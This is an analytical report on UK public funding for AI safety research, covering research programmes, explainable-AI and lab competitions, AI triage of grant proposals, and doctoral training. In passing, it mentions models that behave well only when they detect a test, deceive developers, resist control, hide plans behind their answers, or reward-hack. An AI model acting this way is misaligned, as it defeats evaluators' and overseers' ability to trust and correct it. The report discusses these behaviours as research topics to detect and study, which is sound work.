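AdSoLve, at Queen Mary University of London, builds tests for language models in medicine and law. According to Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025), three NHS trusts piloted AdSoLve's toolkit, which cut the demographic bias identified in diagnostic tools by 15 per cent and raised clinicians' confidence in AI-generated insights by 20 per cent. The report gives no sample size or starting level for either figure. The rise in confidence is an improvement only if the insights were correct, since trusting wrong ones more would make clinicians' decisions worse.

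PHAWM, at Glasgow, builds software that lets people with no background in AI audit a system that affects them. The team ran workshops with 17 patients, teachers and parents on health and with 96 professionals in cultural heritage, and had released a first open-source version by October 2025. Participants preferred to record an "event" instead of a "harm", so that an audit could include good outcomes. This approach should find problems that an engineer would not think to look for, but it is less likely to find faults that users can't see, such as a model behaving well only when it detects a test.

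A smaller project, DOMINOS, continued the verification work under Radu Calinescu of York, who had also led the TAS node on resilience. His team developed software that checks the social, legal and ethical requirements for a robot before anyone relies on them. One rule might require a care robot to call for help whenever a patient falls, while another forbids it from sharing information about a patient without consent. If the patient is unconscious, the robot can't obey both. Once the team has expressed the rules in logic, a program can search for such conflicts. The software can show that the rules are consistent, but people still have to decide whether they are good. The work won a Distinguished Paper Award at the 2024 International Conference on Software Engineering, and the team is applying it to a robot for breast screening.

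### How much was technical safety research

For this estimate, a project counts as technical safety research if its main product is a method, tool or experiment for making an AI system behave reliably and as intended, or for checking that it does. Legal analysis, ethical guidance, teaching materials, opinion surveys and ordinary applications of AI do not count.

For TAS, the rule covers the four nodes marked in the table, which received £12 million, or 36 per cent of the budget. This figure overstates their technical work because the nodes also employed people from other fields, such as Bristol's specialists in ethics, law and social science. But it also leaves out any technical work at the hub and at the Edinburgh and Heriot-Watt nodes. Adding those two nodes would raise the share to 53 per cent.

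Responsible AI UK's annual report lists 28 research projects. AdSoLve, PHAWM and DOMINOS clearly meet the rule. Another five are borderline, judging by their short descriptions. They deal with assurance for safety-critical systems, bias in language tools for mental health, adaptive robots in healthcare, the cultural assumptions of image generators, and a test environment for AI regulation. Between 11 and 29 per cent of the projects therefore meet the rule, depending on how many of the borderline ones count. The share of money is higher because two of the three clear cases are keystones. Those two received about £7 million together, which is about 40 per cent of the money that went to projects and 20 per cent of the whole £35 million.

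On this count, about £19 million of the two programmes' £69 million paid for technical safety research. None of Responsible AI UK's 28 projects is mainly about whether an advanced model might deceive its developers or resist their control, so the total for that kind of alignment research is probably close to zero.

The rest of the portfolio includes courses on AI for lawyers, a handbook for every secondary school in Scotland, research on AI-generated music from neglected traditions, and a study of how people in the street react to delivery robots. One of the three enterprise fellowships funded a system that reduces waste in banana processing.

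### How broad the label should be

Responsible AI UK has argued to Parliament for a broader view of AI safety. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, written evidence from September 2025, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues pointed out that the AI Security Institute concentrates on misuse and attempts to bypass safeguards. They said this leaves out bias and fairness, and that a government or business could violate people's rights with "perfectly safe AI tools". One of the co-authors runs Responsible AI UK, which has an obvious interest in the argument, but their main example is a good one.

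The Home Office plans to use facial analysis to estimate the age of asylum seekers who say they are under 18. Banks and online retailers already use similar software. Kiden and colleagues cite research showing that trauma can speed up biological ageing in children, so the software may classify some of the children who most need protection as adults. A purely technical team could easily miss this error if it tested the software only on ordinary teenagers. Someone who works with refugees would know which faces to test, and an engineer could then measure the error.

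The argument against breadth is that it leaves little money for work on the most capable models. UKRI would not fund a keystone bid without "a mix of technical and non-technical disciplines". Computer scientists who wanted to study how a language model represents its goals would have had to recruit, for example, a lawyer or a sociologist, even if the work didn't need one. The call listed AI safety under one of its three themes, alongside privacy, labour rights and sustainability. Under another, it noted that the government had recently drawn attention to longer-term safety, and said that short- to medium-term risks remained unresolved.

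The terms also made large experiments difficult. Applicants could ask for equipment costing more than £10,000 only in exceptional cases, so a team that needed a lot of computing power had to find it elsewhere. One researcher at Responsible AI UK won 50,000 processor hours on the national Isambard-AI supercomputer for work on AI, climate policy and finance. That equals eight processors running for almost nine months, which is enough for useful experiments on an existing open model but far less than a company uses to train a leading one.

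The label explains only some of the gaps in the two portfolios. EPSRC planned TAS before chatbots were in wide use, when it was reasonable to focus on the dangers of machines such as driverless cars. TAS also had to cross disciplines to qualify for the Strategic Priorities Fund, so a narrower bid might have received nothing. By the time of the keystone competition, the government had set up the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, to study advanced models. Responsible AI UK could reasonably leave that work to the institute, as long as academics could get funding for it elsewhere.

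The requirement that every large project mix disciplines is harder to defend, because a broad programme can fund a narrow technical project alongside a legal one and bring the teams together where they have something to discuss. TAS came closer to this, with separate nodes for verifiability and governance. Responsible AI UK asked each keystone team to cover the range of disciplines itself, which suits research on policing better than research on how neural networks work internally.

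### When the grants end

The TAS programme has ended. Its Bristol node closed after three years, its Lancaster node published its final report in October 2024, and EPSRC now describes the programme in the past tense. Responsible AI UK is still running. Its four-year term would end in 2027, although its keystone projects could last until spring 2028. In January 2026 it awarded 11 collaboration grants, averaging about £18,000, on subjects including voice software in hospitals and AI and the gender pay gap. A newer project, REASSURE, covers assurance for frontline and financial services. Responsible AI UK's plans for 2026 emphasised economic growth, NHS adoption of AI, skills, security and better ways to measure how AI systems perform.

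When a grant ends, professors and lecturers usually keep their jobs, while postdoctoral researchers on fixed-term contracts need a new grant or a new employer. Responsible AI UK reports that several of its early-career researchers have found permanent posts, including lectureships at Southampton and Liverpool. But in August 2025, the database where its grant holders record their results had only seven entries showing where people went next, from a community of more than 150 researchers. It also recorded £1.9 million in further funding. The programme itself estimated at least £3 million, which is less than a tenth of what UKRI has put in and would keep only a small part of the workforce together.

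Some of the cooperation between universities was a condition of funding. EPSRC required the holder of one TAS grant to work in partnership with the hub and nodes under a formal collaboration agreement. Such a duty ends with the grant. The Southampton network lasted because Responsible AI UK began while TAS was still running and paid for a partnership between the TAS hub and Good Systems. Calinescu's group at York also moved from TAS to Responsible AI UK, and the university had separate charitable funding for work on assurance.

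A network can also last if several grants support it. In September 2025 Responsible AI UK and two of EPSRC's newer AI hubs held the first UK AI Research Symposium, which drew 340 people from 59 institutions. Almost a third were postdoctoral researchers. The organisers planned a second symposium for 2026. The hubs could continue the symposium after Responsible AI UK closes, but they study collective intelligence and AI on small devices, so they would have less reason to keep safety on the programme.

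## EPSRC's 2026 calls on explainable AI and new AI methods

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026. In it, UKRI committed £1.6 billion to AI over the four years to 2030, more than to any other single area, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The sum includes work that UKRI will do on DSIT's behalf, which may change as plans develop, but excludes UKRI's AI spending through its other programmes.

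The strategy has six priorities: developing the technology, using AI in research, skills, adoption by businesses and public services, responsible and trustworthy AI, and data and computing infrastructure. UKRI promised a delivery plan but attached no budget to any of the priorities, so the strategy doesn't show how much of the money is for trustworthy AI, let alone technical safety.

Alignment comes up once, in the foreword by Charlotte Deane, who heads EPSRC. She wrote that deploying AI safely would require UKRI to take account of alignment, environmental impact, malicious use and regulation. None of the actions UKRI then lists mentions alignment. The closest to addressing misuse is a plan to work with national security agencies on AI for intelligence, cyber defence and protecting infrastructure, which is more about using AI for defence than preventing its misuse.

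UKRI's plans for trustworthy AI are more concrete. It will support technical research on assurance, safety, explainability and bias, as well as social measures. By 2031 it wants regulated sectors to be using AI systems that are demonstrably safe, fair and accountable. This continues the approach of Responsible AI UK, which has worked on AI in hospitals and courts, and has little to do with controlling the most capable models.

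The strategy also presents explainability as a technology to sell. UKRI lists it among the fields where the UK can lead the world, along with agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and edge computing (running AI on local devices instead of in data centres).

### Researchers' ideas and government priorities

UKRI now sorts most of its money into three "buckets": £14.5 billion for curiosity-driven research, £8.3 billion for the priorities of government and society, and £7.4 billion for innovative companies. Patrick Vallance, the science minister, gave these totals for the spending review period to a House of Lords committee in March 2026 (Science and Technology Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). The remaining £8.4 billion of the £38.6 billion total covers infrastructure, skills and similar costs, and some of the AI money comes from there.

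Times Higher Education reported that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, said half the budget will back discovery and curiosity-driven research. That roughly matches Vallance's figures for the three buckets (48 per cent) but not for the whole budget (38 per cent). The curiosity-driven money also includes the block grant. Vallance said funding for investigator-led projects would rise from £737 million a year to £866 million by the end of the period, an increase of 17.5 per cent before inflation.

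The peers had received many letters from scientists who feared cuts, partly because several research councils had paused their grant competitions. Vallance replied that the pauses were administrative, that curiosity-driven research was growing, and that UKRI's communications had been "terrible".

He also told the committee that the industrial strategy influences funding for government priorities and for companies, but not for curiosity-driven research. Researchers seeking responsive-mode funding for a speculative safety project therefore don't need to explain how it would help economic growth, though they may well need to in a directed call.

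### The explainable AI pilot

From 11 August to 20 October 2026, UKRI ran a directed call, *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)*, for "speculative and high-risk fundamental research" that might greatly improve people's ability to explain future AI systems. The call is a pilot for a possible series on new topics in AI. It belongs to a programme named after the eight sectors of the industrial strategy, so the money probably comes from the bucket for government priorities.

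The UK Energy Research Centre (UKERC) listing *Next generation artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a total fund of £12.05 million and a maximum award of £602,500, which is exactly enough for 20 projects of the maximum size. Both figures are full economic costs, of which UKRI will pay 80 per cent, or £482,000 for the largest project and £9.64 million for the whole competition. UKRI's own call rounds the total to "up to £10 million".

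Projects start on 1 February 2027 and last up to two years. UKRI does not expect them to produce a new AI model or a company, or to achieve all their goals, and it considers a failed approach useful if others can learn from it. It particularly wanted early- and mid-career applicants. Each person could appear on up to two applications but lead only one. UKRI did not limit the number of applications from each university, though it kept the right to do so.

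These terms suit a small technical team much better than those of Responsible AI UK's keystone competition did. The pilot allows multidisciplinary teams but does not require them, and it excludes projects that are mostly social science, law, policy or ethics. It will also pay for computing time.

Some of the other conditions fit safety research less well. UKRI will not fund incremental work or the continuation of an existing project. A group with a method for finding hidden behaviour in a small model might want to test it on a model a hundred times larger. That test is probably the most useful thing the group could do, but a reviewer could fairly call it incremental. The fixed dates are awkward too, because UKRI will extend a project only for reasons to do with people, such as parental leave. A team that loses months waiting for computing time can't get them back.

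### How applicants judge one another

UKRI is using distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. There is no panel, and applicants cannot respond to criticism. Each application receives up to eight reviews, which UKRI uses to rank the applications. Each team reviews about eight proposals, and UKRI rejects the application of any team that doesn't submit its reviews on time. An algorithm assigns the proposals so that reviewers cannot improve their own position by marking others down. UKRI makes the final decision and may adjust the ranking to balance the subjects it funds.

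The main attraction is speed. Times Higher Education reported that an earlier trial of the method cut the time from deadline to decision by 53 to 65 per cent. The pilot's projects start 104 days after the deadline, whereas UKRI's targeted calls in 2025–26 typically took longer than that just to reach a decision.

Distributed review should also help with the shortage of senior reviewers in a young field. A proposal on the inner workings of language models will at least go to people who work on explaining AI. But averaging eight opinions tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes. A strange idea that two reviewers love and six distrust would do badly, even though UKRI said it wanted such ideas.

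### How close explainability comes to safety

Explainable AI includes different kinds of research. One kind explains a single output after the system has produced it. For example, a bank might tell a customer that its software would have approved her loan if she had earned £2,000 more. This helps her challenge the decision, but reveals little about what the software would do in an unfamiliar situation. A language model can also explain its own answer, but the explanation may be convincing without accurately describing how the model reached that answer.

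Mechanistic interpretability, another of UKRI's examples, is much closer to alignment research. Researchers record the activity inside a neural network and look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step in a calculation. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the model's behaviour changes as they predicted. If they could find the pattern that accompanies deliberate deception, they could monitor for it even when the model's answers looked honest. Both AI companies and academic groups work on this.

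One of the three remaining examples on UKRI's list is examining the steps a system takes, including the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, their use of tools and their exchanges with other models. This is also close to alignment research, because a model's written reasoning may reveal a plan that its answer conceals. The other two are building systems that are easier to interpret from the start and measuring how confident a system should be. Both can make AI more reliable, whether or not anyone is worried about its aims.

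Most of the pilot should count as technical safety research under the rule applied earlier to TAS and Responsible AI UK, because its main products will be methods for checking how AI systems behave. That could add as much as £9.6 million to the £19 million estimated for the two older programmes. The amount for alignment depends on which applicants win funding. If a quarter of the money went to mechanistic interpretability and the study of models' reasoning, that would be about £2.4 million, which is small but more than either older programme seems to have spent on such questions.

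UKRI's stated reasons for the call may push the choice the other way. It describes concerns about transparency, safety, bias and accountability as barriers to trust, regulation and adoption. Applicants must say how success would serve the industrial strategy and the AI Opportunities Action Plan, the government's programme for AI-led growth, although UKRI accepts that the rewards may be distant and speculative. On those grounds, applicants can easily justify work on an explanation that satisfies a hospital's regulator, but they will find it harder to justify a tool for detecting a model that hides its aims, unless the reviewers already think that models might do so.

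### From one laboratory to two

The Fundamental AI Research Lab was a much larger competition, and explainability was only one of many subjects that bidders could propose. EPSRC wanted work that might change the course of AI development in areas that commercial laboratories neglect as too early-stage or too risky. This is close to the economists' case for public research. But bidders were also told not to duplicate what the leading companies emphasise, which could count against alignment research, since those companies have large safety teams.

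EPSRC had to run the competition quickly. UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form*, which an EPSRC manager signed on 24 February 2026, shows that the council waited for DSIT to confirm the money, then gave the universities in its strategic framework a week's notice before the competition opened. Bids closed on 31 March, and interviews followed on 16 and 17 April. The form acknowledges that the timetable could disadvantage people with caring responsibilities and that EPSRC could not fully make up for this.

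The vision for the laboratory and the quality of the team were the primary criteria. Ethics and responsible innovation, which covers misuse and accidental harm, was a secondary criterion with a 500-word limit. EPSRC planned to look at it in more depth at the second stage.

On 23 June the government announced two winners instead of one and raised the total from £40 million to up to £60 million over six years. These totals cover only the council's share, unlike the total for the explainable AI fund. The last full-cost figure in the table assumes that the original call's terms apply to both laboratories.

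| Competition | Full economic cost | Council's share |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI, largest single project | £602,500 | £482,000 |
| Explainable AI, whole fund | £12.05 million | £9.64 million |
| One laboratory, as planned | £49.4 million | £39.9 million |
| Two laboratories, as announced | About £74 million | Up to £60 million |

Together, the two laboratories could therefore receive about six times as much as the explainable AI pilot, or about twice as much per year. Each laboratory gets less than the single winner would have received. Ntumba, in *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD*, puts the Oxford laboratory's share at £30 million.

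### What the laboratories plan to do

Oxford leads the British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), with UCL and Imperial College London. The University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab* (2026) describes three lines of research. The first is a search for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of training a neural network, in which a program measures the error in the network's output and works backwards to adjust each connection. The second is training AI to work with people, for example as a "co-scientist" that suggests ideas and tests them. The third concerns robots that learn from limited data using their onboard computers. BOLD plans to begin with 12 fellows and 18 PhD students.

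UCL leads the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), with Cambridge, Edinburgh and Oxford. Its director, David Barber, also runs an EPSRC-funded hub on generative AI. He told Niven in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that experience from the hub had greatly strengthened the bid. SOFAIR aims to design open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, and is building its own large model as a testbed. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*, the lab hopes to address current systems' weaknesses in robust reasoning, awareness of uncertainty and explainability.

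Neither laboratory has a research programme devoted to safety. SOFAIR comes closer, because models that can estimate their own uncertainty are safer to rely on. BOLD's leaders want systems that "operate safely and effectively in the real world" and are better aligned with human needs. However, they describe this as a quality of the AI they will build and have announced no separate work on testing for it. Both laboratories mainly aim to make AI cheaper, more capable and less dependent on a few American companies.

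Their success could make some safety problems harder. BOLD will publish its models' weights, the numbers that a network learns in training, so anyone will be able to download and alter the models. Outside researchers could then inspect them closely, which would help academics who have no access to companies' internal systems. But nobody could recall a dangerous model, and no company would be able to notice misuse if the model ran on an ordinary computer. A new training method might also make existing safety techniques less relevant, as language models did to the 2016 proofs on interruptible agents. But the same laboratories could also find designs that are easier to understand than today's. EPSRC could make that more likely by asking each laboratory to test its new methods for safety as it develops them.

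The two laboratories will have the computing power to run such tests. The original call guaranteed 3 million processor hours on the AI Research Resource, the government's network of supercomputers, for the first 18 months and up to 2 million hours a year after that. Either rate would keep about 228 specialised processors running continuously. A year's allocation at that rate is 40 times the 50,000 hours that one Responsible AI UK researcher won, but tiny compared with the systems on which companies train their leading models. The government can interrupt the work for national priorities. The UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper* values the laboratories' computing at tens of millions of pounds, but gives no new figure for hours.

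### Staged reviews

Each laboratory receives about £8 million at first, according to UKRI. The remaining £44 million or so of the £60 million depends on an assessment that UKRI scheduled for autumn 2026. Under EPSRC's original timetable, the outcome was due by the start of February 2027.

A staged review limits how much the government can lose on a bad choice. It also let EPSRC keep the first application short, and the timetable gives staff on temporary contracts at least six months' warning if funding will stop. EPSRC funds doctoral students separately for the full six years, so they would not be affected.

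Whether the review saves money depends on how well it predicts which laboratories will succeed. Suppose the government funds four laboratories at £30 million each, and one of them will eventually produce something valuable. Without reviews, that success costs £120 million. With a perfect review after each laboratory has spent £8 million, the government stops the other three and pays £54 million in total. If the review is no better than tossing a coin, the government stops two at random and spends £76 million for an even chance of the success. That averages £152 million per success, which is more than it would pay with no review.

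Under EPSRC's call, the full application is due about six months after the start. Few laboratories would have results by then, as many of their researchers would only just have arrived, so the assessors will have to judge plans, people and partners instead. They may also find it hard to reject an application. According to the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*, Kedar Pandya, EPSRC's director for strategy, called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" at its launch event, before the review.

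Judging laboratories by their partners would be a particular problem for one devoted to safety. EPSRC expects substantial contributions from industry and wants the laboratories to be moving towards financial independence by the end of the grant. BOLD already has support from the chip makers NVIDIA and AMD, two trading firms, and companies that will pay for PhD students. These companies can expect better or cheaper AI in return. It is harder to see who, apart from an insurer or a charity, would pay for a proof that a popular design is unsafe.

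The argument from economic growth has a similar weakness. Ministers can count the jobs created when a laboratory founds a company, but they can't count the accidents it prevents, so the laboratory's concerns look unfounded. Safety researchers can still honestly argue that their work supports growth, because hospitals and banks won't buy systems they can't trust. That argument is weakest for rare disasters and for systems that don't exist yet.

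Safety research could still be funded in stages. A review could set early technical tests, such as whether a team's method finds a fault that someone else has deliberately trained into a model, and it would be reasonable to stop funding a team that failed repeatedly. The explainable AI pilot is harsher, since UKRI has reserved no further money for projects that succeed. After their two years, the teams can apply for standard grants and fellowships, with the same odds as other applicants.

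### When software rejects the proposal

Speculative proposals also need people willing to read them. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* reported that an academic network had used AI to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity competition before any person saw them.

The network, CRANE, is led by Oxford and has £6 million from EPSRC, according to ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity*. Like the TAS hub, it distributes some of its grant through its own competitions. This one offered about £580,000, with at most £50,000 towards each project (CRANE, 2026). Some themes in CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* overlapped with AI safety, including the integrity of AI systems and collaboration between people and AI. CRANE's *Call for Proposals* (2026)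 encouraged early-career researchers to apply and let them request their own salaries, so the software may have rejected applications from people who had few other ways to get a first grant.

Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that academics objected and that CRANE had promised by 5 October to redo the review. UKRI does not let reviewers use AI this way in its own competitions. Reviewers in the explainable AI pilot may use generative AI to polish the wording of a review, but not to understand, summarise or evaluate a proposal. The reforms UKRI announced in September include only a retrospective trial of AI assessment, which will compare a model's assessments of old applications with the decisions people made.

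Funders may be tempted to use AI to assess applications because they are receiving so many more of them. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) cites an analysis of 12 funders around the world, whose applications rose by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI have risen by more than 80 per cent in seven years while the number of grants has halved. Salmon points out that tighter budgets also contribute to the competition, so better software would not remove it. The temptation is probably strongest with small grants, where a few hours of several professors' time can cost a noticeable fraction of the award.

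UKRI is giving researchers who study AI review of funding proposals access to data on up to 2,000 past proposals. One team, described in the Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant*, will test language models in several roles, including screening out weak proposals at the start. Such studies can measure how often a model agrees with past panels, but not whether the panels were right. A model could score well by favouring established subjects, and would then be likely to reject an unusual safety proposal for the same reasons as a cautious panel. Researchers could compare the funded proposals with what the projects went on to achieve, but most rejected proposals have no such record.

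## Doctoral training, fellowships and the skills-base argument

Research grants achieve little if universities can't find people to do the research, so funders often justify money for PhD students and research fellows by the people it trains, regardless of how their projects turn out. The argument is that the state should pay for this training because safety research needs specialists who take years to train, and no company gains enough from training them to do it for the whole country. A shortage also affects universities, government, regulators and industry alike, since they all recruit from the same small group.

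Companies train too few people because employees can leave. A company that spends four years teaching someone to verify neural networks must then pay that person the market rate, or lose them to a rival that spent nothing on training. Few students can borrow four years' living costs to repay out of higher earnings later, and the best-paid jobs afterwards may have nothing to do with safety. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow described a similar problem for research results. For a British funder, though, trained people have an advantage over published results, because the country keeps much of the benefit as long as those people stay.

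### Ten applicants for every place

EPSRC trains many of its PhD students in centres for doctoral training, publicly funded programmes that each take a yearly cohort of students in one field. Philip Nelson, then head of EPSRC, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in 2016 that the centres in robotics and AI had about ten applicants for every place. This suggests that a shortage of funded places limited training more than a lack of interest did. The ratio probably exaggerates the shortage, since one person can apply to several centres and some applicants would not be good enough.

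Nelson said that technology companies in California attracted many of the best graduates, but he had no data on how many left. Stephen Muggleton of Imperial College London said that for several years most of his department's graduates had gone into finance after their first degree. More were now staying on for postgraduate work because technology companies wanted them, he said, and DeepMind was "hoovering up quality people" in London.

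In February 2019 the UK government announced 16 doctoral centres in AI, which were to produce 1,000 new PhDs over five years. Its *AI Sector Deal* describes them as part of an effort to attract and keep talent. Times Higher Education reported that UKRI would contribute £100 million, industry £78 million and universities £23 million. Companies were willing to cover nearly two-fifths of the cost, more than one would expect from the skills-base argument. However, partners' contributions to such centres often include staff time and the use of facilities, so companies probably gave much less in cash.

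### The Safe and Trusted AI centre

King's College London and Imperial won one of the 16 centres, the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI CDT). King's College London's *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI* (2019) set out a plan for five yearly cohorts from September 2019, with around 65 students in all. UKRI's £100 million averages £6.25 million per centre, or £100,000 per student, so this centre probably received a little over £6 million. Industry has committed more than £1 million, according to STAI CDT's *Training the next generation of experts*.

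The public money covers little beyond the students' living costs. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* listed an expected tax-free stipend of £21,237 for 2024–25, plus at least £2,500 a year for research expenses. Over four years, these come to about £95,000 per student, before tuition fees or any staff time. Stipends were lower when the centre opened, but it would still have needed other income to run a full training programme.

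Yearly intakes varied. Meroño Peñuela advertised 12 fully funded places for September 2022, while STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports 20 students in the last of the five planned cohorts. Overseas students could make up no more than 30 per cent of a cohort. The limit keeps places for people more likely to stay in Britain, but it also excludes some stronger candidates from abroad.

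Students spend four years on a PhD project and take courses alongside it. STAI CDT's *PhD programme* lists technical classes, the philosophy and ethics of AI, a group project and a hackathon with industrial partners, and internships. One student, Mackenzie Jorgensen, spent six months at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. This supports the claim that government and universities draw on the same people, since the CDT was supplying a public body with skilled staff before they graduated.

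The technical training concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules. This training suits formal verification, as in the TAS programme, but not language models, which became the main concern in AI safety only after the founders chose the subject. A centre that recruits for five years around one method risks training people to work on outdated systems.

### What the students study

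The students' work changed with the field. Papers listed by STAI CDT from the early cohorts cover the safety of programs that learn logical rules, social norms for machines, and proving that a neural network will withstand small changes to its input. Later papers test code written by language models and examine why ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request. Some of the listed papers are further from technical safety, such as a study of what farm workers think of fruit-picking robots.

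The STAI CDT lists research topics for 12 students in its 2024–25 cohort. Under the rule applied earlier to TAS and Responsible AI UK, six are clearly doing technical safety research. Two study the inner workings of neural networks, and a third looks for loopholes that allow reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. These three topics are also close to alignment research. The other three students work on agents that learn by trial and error, the safety of robots' plans, and the auditing tools of the PHAWM project.

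Another four students are borderline, including one who wants generative models to cope better with unfamiliar situations. The last two study crime prediction in London and language models in education. Between 50 and 83 per cent of the cohort therefore works on technical safety, compared with 11 to 29 per cent of projects at Responsible AI UK.

Some safety research also takes place in centres without "safe" in their names. ART-AI, Bath's centre from the same 2018 round, lists theses on a framework for value alignment and on machine learning in safety-critical engineering, as well as on artificial limbs and brain ageing.

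### The centres that followed

UKRI did not renew the King's and Imperial centre in its next round. King's proposed a successor, STaR-AI, which was one of 32 bids that UKRI (2023) invited to the full stage. In October 2023 UKRI announced £117 million for 12 centres, but STaR-AI was not among them.

The decision was not a rejection of the subject. Six of the 32 bids had safety, trust, dependability or responsibility in their titles, and three of them won, compared with nine of the other 26. The three successful centres differ a good deal in how much safety research they do:

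| Centre | Main subject | Planned students |
|---|---|---|
| York | Keeping AI systems safe as they change after release | 60 |
| Edinburgh | Responsible and trustworthy language technology | More than 50 |
| Heriot-Watt and Edinburgh | Dependable AI for robots | Not stated in the outline |

York's centre, SAINTS, is the most clearly devoted to safety. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems (SAINTS)* describes it as the country's first multidisciplinary PhD programme solely on AI safety, and its team includes specialists in law and philosophy. Like the TAS node at Bristol, it deals with systems that change after their safety tests. One example in its outline is a cancer-screening service that has to adapt to new medical knowledge and different hospitals. Most of the centre's examples concern medicine and vehicles rather than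 the most advanced general-purpose models.

The robotics centre kept part of the TAS network together, as its proposed directors, Helen Hastie and Subramanian Ramamoorthy, had each led a TAS node. Edinburgh's language centre studies the systems closest to those that worry alignment researchers, but its students also study design, law and regulation. Alignment is not the main subject of any of the three centres.

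King's has continued the training with other money despite the loss of UKRI funding, although the places available this way look fewer and less certain. In 2024 it offered at least four "aligned" studentships, whose holders join the centre's activities but get their funding elsewhere. BT and EPSRC jointly paid for one. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* for 2025 advertised a single place, attached to PHAWM. King's now also runs STaR-AI itself, a doctoral programme that it says builds on the earlier centre and brings in law and the digital humanities.

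Most of EPSRC's current doctoral centres will take their last students in 2028, according to UKRI's *Doctoral focal award investments*. UKRI has announced more than £40 million for over 320 studentships starting from 2026, in AI, data science and several biological subjects. In its AI strategy, UKRI also promises more doctoral and fellowship routes designed with businesses, as National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy* reports. These routes should lead to jobs, but businesses have little reason to design them around failures that may never appear in their own products.

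### The Turing AI Fellowships

Doctoral centres train new researchers, while the Turing AI Fellowships fund established ones. In November 2026, UKRI named 20 new fellows, backed by more than £39 million (UKRI, 2026). Seventeen hold Pioneer fellowships, for experts in other disciplines who want to use AI, and three hold Global fellowships, for AI researchers moving to Britain.

Few of the 20 fellows are likely to work mainly on AI safety, because the Pioneer scheme is meant for other subjects. Of six fellows' projects, none is clearly about AI safety and one is borderline. In the borderline project, Jocelyn Monroe, an Oxford physicist, will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy AI that can identify extremely rare events. The method might help with rare failures in other systems. The other five projects concern neutrinos, conditions underground, historical wills, protein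 design and health data.

UKRI's *Turing AI Global Fellowships* are better suited to safety research because they require fundamental work on AI. They offered up to five people up to £4.5 million each, for up to five years. Applicants could be of any nationality but had to have lived outside the UK for at least 24 months, so British researchers living abroad could use the scheme to return. Fellows may keep a joint post in industry if they spend at least half their time on the fellowship.

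Two of the conditions could disadvantage a safety specialist. The research must advance AI beyond the state of the art, and that case is easier to make for a new interpretability method than for a careful test of existing models. The host university also needs at least £25 million of live AI research funding and can put forward only two candidates. Doctoral centres count towards the £25 million, so a university that loses one may later be unable to host a fellow.

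| Scheme | Public money per person | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AI doctoral centres, 2018 round | About £100,000 | A PhD student |
| New studentships from 2026 | About £125,000 | A PhD student |
| Turing AI Pioneer Fellowship | About £1.5 million | An expert from another discipline |
| Turing AI Global Fellowship | Up to £4.5 million | An AI researcher and a team |

The figure for Pioneer fellows is based on the assumption that all three Global fellows receive the maximum. A Global fellowship costs as much as 45 doctoral places at the 2018 rate, which is a lot if the fellow might have come for less. But PhD students need supervisors, and Britain has few senior AI safety researchers, so one good appointment could make many student places more useful.

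### Where the graduates go

STAI CDT (2026) invited six graduates back to speak to current students in July 2026. One worked at a start-up. Another had run a project funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that backs high-risk research. The other four had taken postdoctoral posts, one abroad and one on a project funded by the AI Security Institute. The centre chose the speakers, so their careers can't be used to estimate how many graduates stay in Britain or in safety research. They do show that some people trained with public money from one scheme then worked on projects funded by other public schemes.

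A sister centre in Edinburgh gives a fuller breakdown for its biomedical AI programme. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* reports that, by autumn 2025, 42 per cent of graduates were in industry, 42 per cent in academia, 11 per cent at research organisations and 5 per cent in healthcare. These percentages are consistent with a group of only 19 people. They also don't show how many graduates emigrated, although one listed employer is a Swiss university. Ten years after Nelson told MPs he had no data, there is still little evidence on how many AI graduates leave the country.

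Higher pay elsewhere gives researchers a reason to leave universities, though not necessarily the UK. A new postdoctoral researcher at a British university typically earns between £40,000 and £50,000 a year, on a contract of two or three years. Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times as much. The government has also had to compete on pay. *Research Manager*, a job advert for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives a salary range of £49,000 to £145,000, the top of which is nearly seven times a doctoral stipend. The advert places the post outside the civil service's usual pay framework for digital staff.

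The AI Security Institute's recruitment supports the idea of a shared pool of people. In another advert, the institute sought scientists and engineers with experience of interpretability or of testing models, and said its technical staff included people from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It also sent a speaker to a conference of the AI doctoral centres, and STAI CDT reports that the speaker advised students on careers in AI safety and security. But the institute was willing to hire people with general experience of advanced language models. A doctorate in safety is therefore one of several ways into this work, and there could be enough capable staff even if few people have one.

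### Training people for foreign companies

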